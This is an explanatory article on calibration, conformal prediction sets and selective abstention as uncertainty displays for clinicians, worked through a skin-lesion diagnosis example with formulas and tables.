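# Conformal prediction sets and selective abstention as honest uncertainty displays for human decision makers

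## Three ways for a model to show its uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows a person how likely a decision aid's answer is to be wrong. Most research on these displays concerns classifiers, which are computer models that take an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and score every label on a fixed list. The most common way to present these scores is a point prediction, which is a single answer, often shown with an estimated probability that it is right. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead produces a prediction set, which is a list of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses in advance. Under selective abstention, the model answers only when its scores pass some threshold and otherwise leaves the case to the person. Prediction sets and abstentions can both carry statistical guarantees that outsiders can check against records, which makes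 them candidates for an honest display.

In each arrangement a person makes the final decision, and the display determines what that person learns about the model's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a telehealth doctor who sees a patient's photograph of a skin condition alongside a model's predictions. If the model assigns a moderate probability to a rare but deadly disease, the doctor may send the patient straight to a specialist. The doctor would not see this reason for caution if the display showed only the most likely diagnosis.

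In experiments with clinicians, the form of the display affected diagnostic accuracy. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 raters, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to choose among seven diagnoses and showed them one neural network's output in different forms. Seeing the network's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy, and neither did a gallery of similar images with known diagnoses. The malignancy probability might still have helped with a different decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. When the researchers altered some displays to favor a random wrong diagnosis, raters at every level of experience became less accurate than they were without the network.

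It is debatable whether the person should make the final decision. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed 41 clinicians the class probabilities from their model, PanDerm. The clinicians' accuracy on seven types of lesion rose from 0.69 to 0.80, but PanDerm alone scored 0.81. Across 128 skin conditions, PanDerm alone did clearly better than clinicians using it. In those tests, then, clinicians did not improve on the model's accuracy. The usual argument for keeping a doctor in charge is that the doctor knows things the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history, and that this knowledge is most useful in cases where the model is weak. That argument depends on the display identifying those cases.

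### One photograph, three displays

Suppose a doctor has a photograph of a dark spot on a patient's back. A model scores seven possible diagnoses: 0.66 for an ordinary mole, 0.24 for melanoma, 0.09 for a benign keratosis (a harmless growth of the outer skin) and 0.01 for the other four together. The scores are invented, but the seven diagnoses come from the standard research collection that Tschandl and colleagues used. A designer could turn these scores into three different displays.

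| Display | What the doctor sees | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction with a confidence score | Mole, 66% | Of all answers with a score of 66%, 66% are right |
| Prediction set | Mole or melanoma | At least 90% of all sets contain the true diagnosis |
| Abstention | No answer; please judge this case yourself | Of the answers the model does give, at most 5% are wrong |

The point prediction gives the doctor a definite answer and a warning that it may be wrong. It doesn't show how the model assigned the remaining 34% of the probability, which matters a good deal here because most of it went to melanoma.

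The prediction set shows the doctor that melanoma is a possible diagnosis. Its length also varies with the difficulty of the photograph, so an easy one might yield "mole" alone and a blurred one four diagnoses. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compare this with how people signal doubt and offer alternatives when they are unsure. However, the set omits the model's scores. The model scored the mole almost three times as high as the melanoma, but the doctor sees only "mole or melanoma" and, because they can act on only one plan, has to rank the two without that information.

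An abstention gives the doctor the least information about the spot. The doctor learns that the photograph is hard for the model and has no suggested answer, right or wrong, to rely on. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observes that most models in practical use cannot answer "I don't know". *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) similarly criticizes most skin models for giving a label or a probability with no indication of how reliable it is.

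A designer could also show all seven scores, as both dermatology studies did. This display gives the most information to a doctor who can take in seven numbers, provided the scores mean what they appear to mean.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is the number that a model attaches to an answer as its probability of being right. Scores are calibrated when answers with a score of *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

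$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the score. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Suppose a model classifies 500 skin photographs, giving 200 of its answers a score of 0.80 and the other 300 a score of 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, 160 of the 200 answers and 180 of the 300 should be right. Suppose laboratory results confirm only 130 of the 200, and exactly 180 of the 300. The score of 0.60 is then accurate, but answers scored at 0.80 are right only 65% of the time, so the model is overconfident in the answers a doctor would be most inclined to believe. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers: (200/500) × 0.15 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.06. Real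 scores take many values, so analysts first sort the answers into bins. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that binning tends to make the error look smaller than it is; scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel within a bin.

Neural networks do not produce calibrated scores automatically. The last layer of a network puts out one raw number $z_k$ for each label, and a formula called softmax converts these into scores:

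$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the answer is right. The scores for the spot on the patient's back would come from raw numbers of 2 for mole, 1 for melanoma, 0 for keratosis and −3.5 for each of the other four. Doubling every raw number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the answer is still "mole", but its score rises from 0.66 to 0.87 while melanoma's falls to 0.12.

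Training rewards this inflation. The standard training loss for one photograph is the negative logarithm of the score on its true label. If the spot really is a mole, the doubling cuts the loss from 0.42 to 0.14 without making the model any better at telling moles from melanomas. Guo and colleagues point out that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly and can then reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. The network still makes mistakes on new photographs, and its scores are inflated there too. They compared a small network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on the same image benchmark. The old network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy warranted. Greater size and weaker regularization (the training penalties that keep a model's parameters small)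 were associated with worse calibration, though the researchers do not claim to have shown cause. Memorized training data cannot be the whole explanation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes work showing that even logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident with plenty of data and few parameters.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that often works. It divides all the raw numbers by one constant, which the designer chooses using labelled cases kept out of training. In the example, a constant of 2 would undo the doubling exactly.

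However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image models understate their confidence on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, mostly because its scores were too low. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016. On severely corrupted test images, this kind of correction sometimes made calibration worse. The ranking of the models changed again on medical images. A clinic therefore needs to measure calibration on photographs like its own.

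Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can be nearly useless to a doctor. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks that chose the correct skin diagnosis out of seven 77.76% of the time. A display that showed "78%" beside every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a doctor tell hard photographs from easy ones.

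### Three tests of an honest display

The simplest test of each display in the table is whether its stated frequency is true. That frequency is the accuracy of answers at a given score, the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis (their coverage), or the error rate among the cases the model answered. These frequencies describe a long run of patients and cannot establish whether the spot on one patient's back is a melanoma.

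No single case can refute a claim about frequency, so the second test is whether someone other than the designer can check the frequency against records. The checker needs a log of what the doctor saw and the diagnosis that later proved correct, for enough patients to rule out luck. If 13 of 20 answers scored at 0.80 turn out right, the shortfall could easily be chance. If 130 of 200 do, the shortfall is more than five times the standard error, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. A developer's assurance that its scores are well calibrated may be true and still fail this test if nobody outside can see the log. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in *Trustworthy Algorithms* (2018) that organizations should aim to demonstrate trustworthiness, not to increase trust.

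A display can pass both of these tests and still be used to manipulate people. Suppose a clinic earns a fee for every lesion its doctors remove, and one doctor removes any lesion with at least a 10% chance of melanoma. From photographs, the clinic's model can separate 100 patients with an 18% chance of melanoma from 100 with a 2% chance. If the doctor sees those figures, he operates on 100 patients. But if the clinic merges the two groups and displays 10% for all 200, he operates on everyone. An auditor would still find the figure accurate, because about 20 of the 200 patients do have melanoma. Jain and Perchet (2024) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that, in the long run, a calibration test allows an expert who knows the true probabilities to merge cases in this way, but not to distort the forecasts in any other way. The forecasts must be right on average but can be much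 less informative than what the expert knows.

The third test is therefore that the designer must not have tuned the report to push the reader towards a particular response. It is the hardest of the three to apply because it depends on how the designer chose the display, which a log of displays and diagnoses may not show. Sets and abstentions can fail this test too. Someone has to choose the permitted error rate and the scores that decide which diagnoses appear, and a person with a stake in the doctor's decision could choose them to serve that interest.

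### Honest and helpful

None of these tests measures whether the doctor makes better decisions. Weather forecasters have long treated a forecast's accuracy and its usefulness as separate questions. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished whether a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, whether it matches the weather, and whether anyone benefits from using it.

A display of uncertainty can be honest without being useful, or the reverse. A prediction set that lists all seven diagnoses always contains the right one, and a model that abstains on every photograph never gives a wrong answer. Both are honest but useless. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven diagnoses into benign and malignant and set a high coverage target, most of the resulting sets contained both.

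Dishonest displays may improve decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave better final answers when the display deliberately overstated the confidence of the advice, though the researchers accept that this can mislead the user. The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports worse joint results with both kinds of miscalibration, as people followed bad advice from overconfident models and ignored good advice from underconfident ones. But if overstatement helps even sometimes, a designer who measures only the quality of decisions has a reason to use a dishonest display.

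Prediction sets and abstentions therefore raise two separate questions. The first is whether they pass the three tests, which depends largely on mathematics, records and the designer's freedom of choice. The second is whether people make better decisions with them than with a point prediction and a confidence score, which only experiments with people can answer.

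## How a conformal prediction set is built and what it guarantees

A clinic can achieve the 90% coverage stated for the set "mole or melanoma" without first correcting the model's confidence scores. It takes photographs with known diagnoses that were not used in training, checks how low the model scored the true diagnosis in each, and uses those scores to set a cut-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), traces the idea to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, followed in 2002 and is named for the split between the data used to train the model and the data used to set the cut-off.

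### Building the set

The designer starts with a trained model and an error level α, which is the rate of missed true answers the designer will permit. A target of 90% coverage means α = 0.10. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the remaining steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
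2. Give each of them a conformal score, which is 1 minus the softmax value of its true label. The score is high when the model gave the truth little weight.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the softmax value for every possible label, and put into the set each label whose result is no higher than $\hat{q}$.

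If $p_y(x)$ is the softmax value of label *y* for photograph *x*, the set is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q} \,\}.$$

The calibration data affect only the cut-off. They do not change the softmax values, so despite their name they do not make those values calibrated in the sense of the previous section.

Suppose the clinic has 99 labelled photographs and wants 90% coverage. Then *k* = 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, each prediction set includes every diagnosis with a softmax value of at least 0.18. The clinic then applies this cut-off to three new patients.

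The first photograph is clear. The model gives 0.95 to mole, 0.03 to melanoma and 0.02 to the other five diagnoses together, so the set is "mole". The second is the dark spot from the previous section, with 0.66 for mole, 0.24 for melanoma and 0.09 for keratosis. Two diagnoses reach the cut-off of 0.18, so the doctor sees "mole or melanoma". The third is badly blurred, and the model spreads its softmax values almost evenly: 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12. No diagnosis reaches the cut-off, so the set is empty.

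An empty set is a by-product of the cut-off and does not mean that the patient has none of the seven conditions. It is awkward because the photograph that is hardest for the model to classify produces the shortest list. With a cut-off of 0.18, an empty set is possible only with at least six labels, because five scores below 0.18 cannot add up to 1. The same arithmetic limits the longest list to five labels, however poor the photograph. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, but the 10% of misses that the method allows already includes these cases. A designer who doesn't want to show a blank can show the top-scoring label instead, which can only raise coverage.

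### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent random draws from one population of patients are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients, even though those draws are not independent. Photographs from a new camera might not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, a problem that a later section covers.

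The new patient's set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a conformal score no higher than the threshold. The doctor doesn't know this score, but the proof concerns only how it ranks among the 99 calibration scores. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted.

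The new score is below the 90th smallest calibration score if at most 89 calibration scores are lower than it. In other words, it must occupy one of the first 90 positions out of 100, and the probability of that is 90/100. For any *n* and α, the same argument gives

$$P(Y \in C(X)) = P(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1/(*n*+1) to the coverage. Ties between scores can push it higher but not lower.

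The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new patient. With 100 calibration photographs, using the 90th smallest score as the cutoff would give coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. With only eight photographs, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the designer must list every diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and it doesn't require knowing how common each disease is. But it holds only if the designer doesn't use the calibration data until the scoring rule is final. If the model had trained on those 99 photographs, its scores on them would probably be too low, and a new patient's score would tend to rank near the top. Even using the calibration data to pick the better of two models removes the guarantee, as an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrates.

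### One clinic has one calibration sample

The 90% coverage in the proof is an average over both the new patients who might arrive and the patients who might have ended up in the calibration sample. A clinic draws that sample once and may then use the resulting threshold for years. If the sample happened to contain unusually easy photographs, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will stay below 90% for as long as the clinic uses it.

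For independent draws from one population, statisticians know exactly how large this effect is. (Exchangeability alone is not enough here.) If there are no ties, the long-run coverage of a threshold from one random calibration sample follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, give its two parameters as *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n*+1)α rounded down. With 99 photographs and α = 0.10 this is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

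$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{101}} \approx 0.03.$$

The clinic's actual coverage could therefore easily be 87% or 93%. It would be below 90% for about 46% of possible calibration samples, and below 85% for about 6%.

The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. With 399 calibration photographs the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, and with 999 it is just under 1. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

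A clinic that wants more assurance that its own threshold gives at least 90% coverage can choose a higher one. Using the 94th smallest of its 99 scores would reduce the chance of coverage below 90% from about 46% to about 6%. The lists would be longer, because a higher threshold lets more diagnoses in.

### How the choice of score changes the sets

The rank argument works for any conformal score, even a useless one. Suppose the designer ignored the photograph and gave every diagnosis a random number between 0 and 1. The threshold would be near 0.9, and each diagnosis, including the true one, would enter the set about 90% of the time. The doctor would see an average of 6.3 of the seven diagnoses, chosen at random. The display would be useless to the doctor even though its coverage was correct, so coverage alone isn't evidence of a good model. A good model and score produce short sets, with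 the longer ones going to the hard cases.

These two aims can conflict. If the softmax values were the true probabilities, a single cut-off like 0.18 would give the shortest sets on average for a given marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases. It would do this partly by leaving out the true label more often on hard photographs, where including it would take many labels. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object to using the same cut-off when one label has nearly all the probability as when every label has about the same. They propose a different score, now known as adaptive prediction sets (APS).

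APS starts from what a designer would do with perfect probabilities: go down the ranking, adding up the values, and stop when the total reaches 90%. Real softmax values are too unreliable for that to give 90% coverage. APS therefore uses the running total itself as the conformal score:

$$s(x,y) = \text{the sum of } p_{y'}(x) \text{ over all labels } y' \text{ ranked at or above } y.$$

For the dark spot, mole has a score of 0.66, melanoma 0.66 + 0.24 = 0.90 and keratosis 0.99. The clinic computes this score for the true diagnosis in each of its 99 calibration photographs and again takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. The table compares the two rules on the three photographs. Each percentage is the chance that the set contains the true diagnosis if the softmax values are the true probabilities.

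| Photograph | Fixed cut-off at 0.18 | APS with threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Mole (95%) | Mole (95%) |
| Dark spot | Mole or melanoma (90%) | Mole or melanoma (90%) |
| Blurred | Empty (0%) | Six of the seven diagnoses (88%) |

With APS, the blurred photograph gets a long list, which is a much better description of what the model can offer. The cost is a longer average list. Suppose that, of 1,000 new patients, 720 have clear photographs, 240 have photographs like the dark spot and 40 have blurred ones. The fixed cut-off lists 1.2 diagnoses per patient and includes the truth for 684 + 216 + 0 = 900 of them. APS lists 1.44 and includes it for about 935. (It overshoots the target because so few kinds of photograph produce many tied scores.)

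Romano and colleagues tested their method, APS, on simulated data with ten labels, where one feature took a very different value in a fifth of the cases. They estimated coverage in the slice of the data where it was lowest. When they supplied the true probabilities, APS still reached its 90% target in that slice, while a fixed cut-off fell well short. With probabilities from a trained model, APS was at or slightly below the target, and its sets were only slightly larger than those from the fixed cut-off. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly across cases than other conformal methods.

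The basic APS rule can return an empty set even on a very easy photograph. If the model gives mole a probability of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the running total passes the threshold at the first label, so no label is included. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the label at which the total reaches or passes the threshold, which makes the sets somewhat larger than the guarantee requires. Romano and colleagues use a random number to decide whether to include that last label. This brings coverage closer to the target, but the same photograph can then produce different sets on two runs. Their rule can also return an empty set. Even with perfect probabilities, this happens one time in six when the target is 50% and the top label has a probability of 0.6.

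APS has a more serious problem when there are many possible labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The softmax values of low-ranked labels are tiny, and their order is mostly random. When the true labels of some calibration images rank that low, the threshold rises to include them, so many other images get large prediction sets.

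Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets or RAPS, adds a penalty to the score of every label beyond a chosen rank:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s(x,y) + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; r - r_0),$$

where *r* is the label's rank and the designer chooses λ and $r_0$. With λ = 0.1 and $r_0$ = 2, the fifth-ranked label carries an extra 0.3. The designer computes the threshold from scores that already include the penalty, so the rank argument applies as before. With one network and a 90% target, APS sets held 19 labels on average and RAPS sets held 2, at almost the same coverage. A person can read two labels far more easily than nineteen. However, the penalty also works against long lists for images that really are hard, and the researchers acknowledge that short sets and sets that reflect difficulty are often competing goals.

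### Coverage for one patient

All of these methods guarantee marginal coverage, which can hold even when the sets fail for a whole group. In the example of 1,000 patients, the fixed cut-off met its 90% target exactly but missed the true diagnosis of all 40 patients with blurred photographs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more extreme case, in which marginal coverage is also 90% but the sets are always right for a group that makes up 90% of the population and always wrong for the remaining 10%.

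A patient would presumably prefer a guarantee for people with exactly their photograph:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No useful method can guarantee case-level coverage, which the technical literature usually calls conditional coverage, without assumptions about how the data arise. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits this result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. For numerical predictions, such as a patient's blood pressure next month, such a guarantee would require intervals of infinite expected length.

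The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any photograph and any diagnosis, however implausible the pairing. It then considers a second population, identical to the real one except that one patient in a million has exactly this photograph and this diagnosis. A method that guarantees case-level coverage for every population must list the diagnosis for this photograph at least 90% of the time in the second population. But a calibration sample of 99 patients would almost never include one of the added patients, so the method would almost always work from the same data as in the real population. It must therefore list the diagnosis at a rate of at least close to 90% in the real population too. Making the added patients rarer brings this minimum rate as close to 90% as desired.

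Since the argument works for every pairing of photograph and diagnosis, every diagnosis must appear in at least 90% of the sets for every photograph. With seven diagnoses, the sets must average at least 6.3 diagnoses, which is no better than including each diagnosis at random with 90% probability. The theorem assumes that the probability of any exact photograph recurring is zero. Later work extended it to data in which exact repeats are possible but very rare, which surely includes digital photographs of skin.

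Weaker guarantees can also require much larger prediction sets. Suppose a designer wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, without naming the groups in advance. A crude solution is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its patients. The textbook shows that, for numerical predictions, no method can do much better than this. A designer who names a few large groups beforehand can do better, as a later section explains. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is one of many recent attempts to find a guarantee between the two extremes.

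If the softmax values approach the true probabilities as the training data grow, APS approaches coverage at a fixed level for almost every individual case. *CAS* (2026), a paper that uses APS in AI search systems, also distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds for a calibration sample of any size, from case-level coverage, which is an approximation that holds only in the limit. A clinic cannot confirm from its records that it has reached that limit for a particular photograph, because it has only one patient with that photograph.

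### What "90%" means to the doctor

When a doctor sees "mole or melanoma" at 90%, the 90% means that the procedure's sets include the true diagnosis for about nine in ten patients, as long as new patients resemble those in the calibration data. With 99 calibration photographs, the actual share can be several percentage points higher or lower.

The doctor can't conclude from the 90% guarantee that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two conditions. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists of each length, so single diagnoses might be right 95% of the time, while lists of three might include the right diagnosis only 80% of the time.

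The most dangerous mistake would be to treat a diagnosis missing from the prediction set as ruled out. If 5% of a clinic's patients have melanoma, the sets could omit melanoma for all of those patients and still reach 95% coverage.

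## How an abstention rule is built and what it guarantees

Some doctors would rather have one diagnosis or none than a list. The designer can add an abstention rule for them, which withholds the diagnosis when the confidence score falls below a threshold. The oldest method sets the threshold according to how harmful a mistake would be. Newer methods set it using calibration data, so that the error rate among the diagnoses given stays below a stated limit.

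### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs the clinic $C_e$, an abstention costs $C_a$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the top diagnosis is right with probability *p*, answering costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described this rule as optimum, meaning that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of abstentions. If a wrong diagnosis is as bad as ten abstentions, the threshold is 0.90. The model then outputs "mole" for the clear photograph, which it scored at 0.95, and abstains on the dark spot, which it scored at 0.66. Outputting "mole" for 100 patients with such a spot would produce 34 errors, which are as bad as 340 abstentions. If an error is only twice as bad as an abstention,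 the threshold falls to 0.50 and the doctor sees "mole" for the dark spot too.

The rule can take into account that missing a melanoma is worse than most other mistakes. The designer calculates the expected loss for each possible answer and has the model abstain if even the lowest is greater than the loss from abstaining. Suppose an abstention has a loss of 1, a missed melanoma 50, and any other error 5. The clear photograph had a 3% chance of melanoma and a 2% chance of something else, so answering "mole" has an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.6. Answering "melanoma" has an expected loss of 4.85. The model should abstain, even though it gives "mole" a 95% probability.

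Chow also showed that the error rate under this rule follows from how often the model abstains at each threshold. If a clinic raises the permitted chance of error from 10% to 11% and 40 more patients get an answer, each of those answers has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so about four will be wrong. In principle, the clinic could predict its error rate this way without checking any diagnoses.

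All of this requires the true probabilities. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) notes that Chow worked on problems where the probabilities are fully known. Softmax values are a poor substitute. In the earlier example, the dark spot's inflated score of 0.87 would pass a threshold of 0.80, although the answer is wrong a third of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

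The costs of errors and abstentions can be as hard to estimate as the probabilities. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages and leaves the driving to a person, an event whose cost is hard to compare with that of a wrong decision. A designer can avoid specifying costs by setting a limit on the error rate and looking for the rule that abstains least often within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with Chow's.

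### Selective risk and answer rate

Two numbers describe an abstaining model. The answer rate is the fraction of cases on which it answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener, like most technical authors, call the answer rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains,

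$$\text{answer rate} = P(g(X) = 1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \text{ and } g(X) = 1)}{P(g(X) = 1)}.$$

Take the 1,000 patients from the previous section, of whom 720 have clear photographs, 240 have dark spots and 40 have blurred photographs. If the softmax values are the true probabilities, the clinic has these choices:

| Photographs the model answers | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
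|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 151 | 15% |
| Clear ones and dark spots | 96% | 118 | 12% |
| Clear ones only | 72% | 36 | 5% |

Reducing the selective risk from 15% to 5% leaves the doctor without the model's help on the 280 hardest patients, and the 5% excludes those patients. No threshold can reduce the risk further, because the model has a 5% chance of error even on the clear photographs. If the clinic requires a risk of 2%, this model will always abstain.

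El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how often a model could answer if it must never be wrong. They assumed that labels contain no noise and that one of the rules under consideration classifies every case correctly. Their model answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. With a finite list of rules, the upper bound on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of training examples *m* grows. With infinitely many rules, even simple linear ones, a model that never errs has to abstain every time on some populations. Skin photographs don't satisfy the no-noise assumption, since two spots can look alike and have different diagnoses.

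A threshold uses only a score's ranking of the cases, so an overconfident model can still abstain on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Some scores rank cases much better than others. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax value with a score based on how much the network's output varies when parts of it are switched off at random. When each rule answered 60% of the ImageNet images, the softmax rule was wrong on 10% of its answers and the variation-based rule on more than 20%.

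### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the clinic fixes a threshold and then runs the model on 500 calibration photographs. The model answers 300 of them and gets 6 wrong, so the observed answer rate is 60% and the observed selective risk is 2%. The true selective risk may be higher, because the clinic may have drawn a lucky sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound for this. They look for the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be a 5% event:

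$$\sum_{j=0}^{6} \binom{300}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{300-j} = 0.05.$$

The solution is 3.9%. If the true selective risk were 3.9%, only one in twenty samples of 300 answers would contain six or fewer errors, and a higher risk would make such samples rarer. The clinic can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 4% of the model's answers are wrong. To certify a limit of 2%, it could have allowed no more than one error in the 300 answers. With no errors, the lowest limit it could certify would be 1%.

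The guarantee requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from the same population as the new patients, but it holds even if the model or its score is poor. The 95% means that if many clinics followed this procedure, each with its own calibration sample, at most 5% would certify a limit that their own model exceeds. This is stronger than the basic guarantee for a conformal set, which holds on average over calibration samples. In the earlier example, 46% of clinics with that basic guarantee fell below their target.

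Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the approach on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and required 99.9% confidence. With an error limit of 1%, the network answered 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. For all six limits they tried, the error rate on new images stayed below the certified bound.

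### Searching over many thresholds

A designer usually searches the calibration data for the loosest threshold that meets the limit. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. Suppose the model's true selective risk exceeds the limit at all 20 thresholds the designer tries, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes could reach 64%. The real figure is probably lower because the thresholds share most of their answered cases, but the designer cannot count on that.

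*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test and limits the chance that any bad threshold passes. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance equally among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at the 0.25% level. The upper bound on the error rate for 6 errors in 300 answers then rises from 3.9% to 5.5%, so a threshold that would have met the 5% error limit on its own no longer does. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate thresholds, and divide the 5% chance among its steps, of which there are nine for 500 cases.

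Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. Before seeing the calibration data, the designer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest, then tests each in order at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The list should not start with too strict a threshold. With a 5% limit on the error rate, a threshold that leaves fewer than 59 answered cases fails even if every answer is right, and the search ends there.

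Another option is to choose the threshold on one sample and certify it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind, along with a Bonferroni version, for a system that checks mathematical answers. As with prediction sets, the designer must fix the whole system before calibration begins. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for certification. If the clinic reserves half of its 500 cases for this step, it might see 3 errors in 150 answers, which is still 2% but gives a looser bound.

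| How the designer chooses the threshold | Level of each test | Observed errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes it in advance | 5% | 6 in 300 | 3.9% |
| Fixed sequence, if all stricter thresholds passed | 5% | 6 in 300 | 3.9% |
| Binary search with nine steps | 0.56% | 6 in 300 | 5.1% |
| Separate sample | 5% | 3 in 150 | 5.1% |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds | 0.25% | 6 in 300 | 5.5% |

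Someone who sees only "6 errors in 300 answers" can't tell which of these bounds applies, because that depends on how many thresholds the designer tried.

### Guarantees that hold on average

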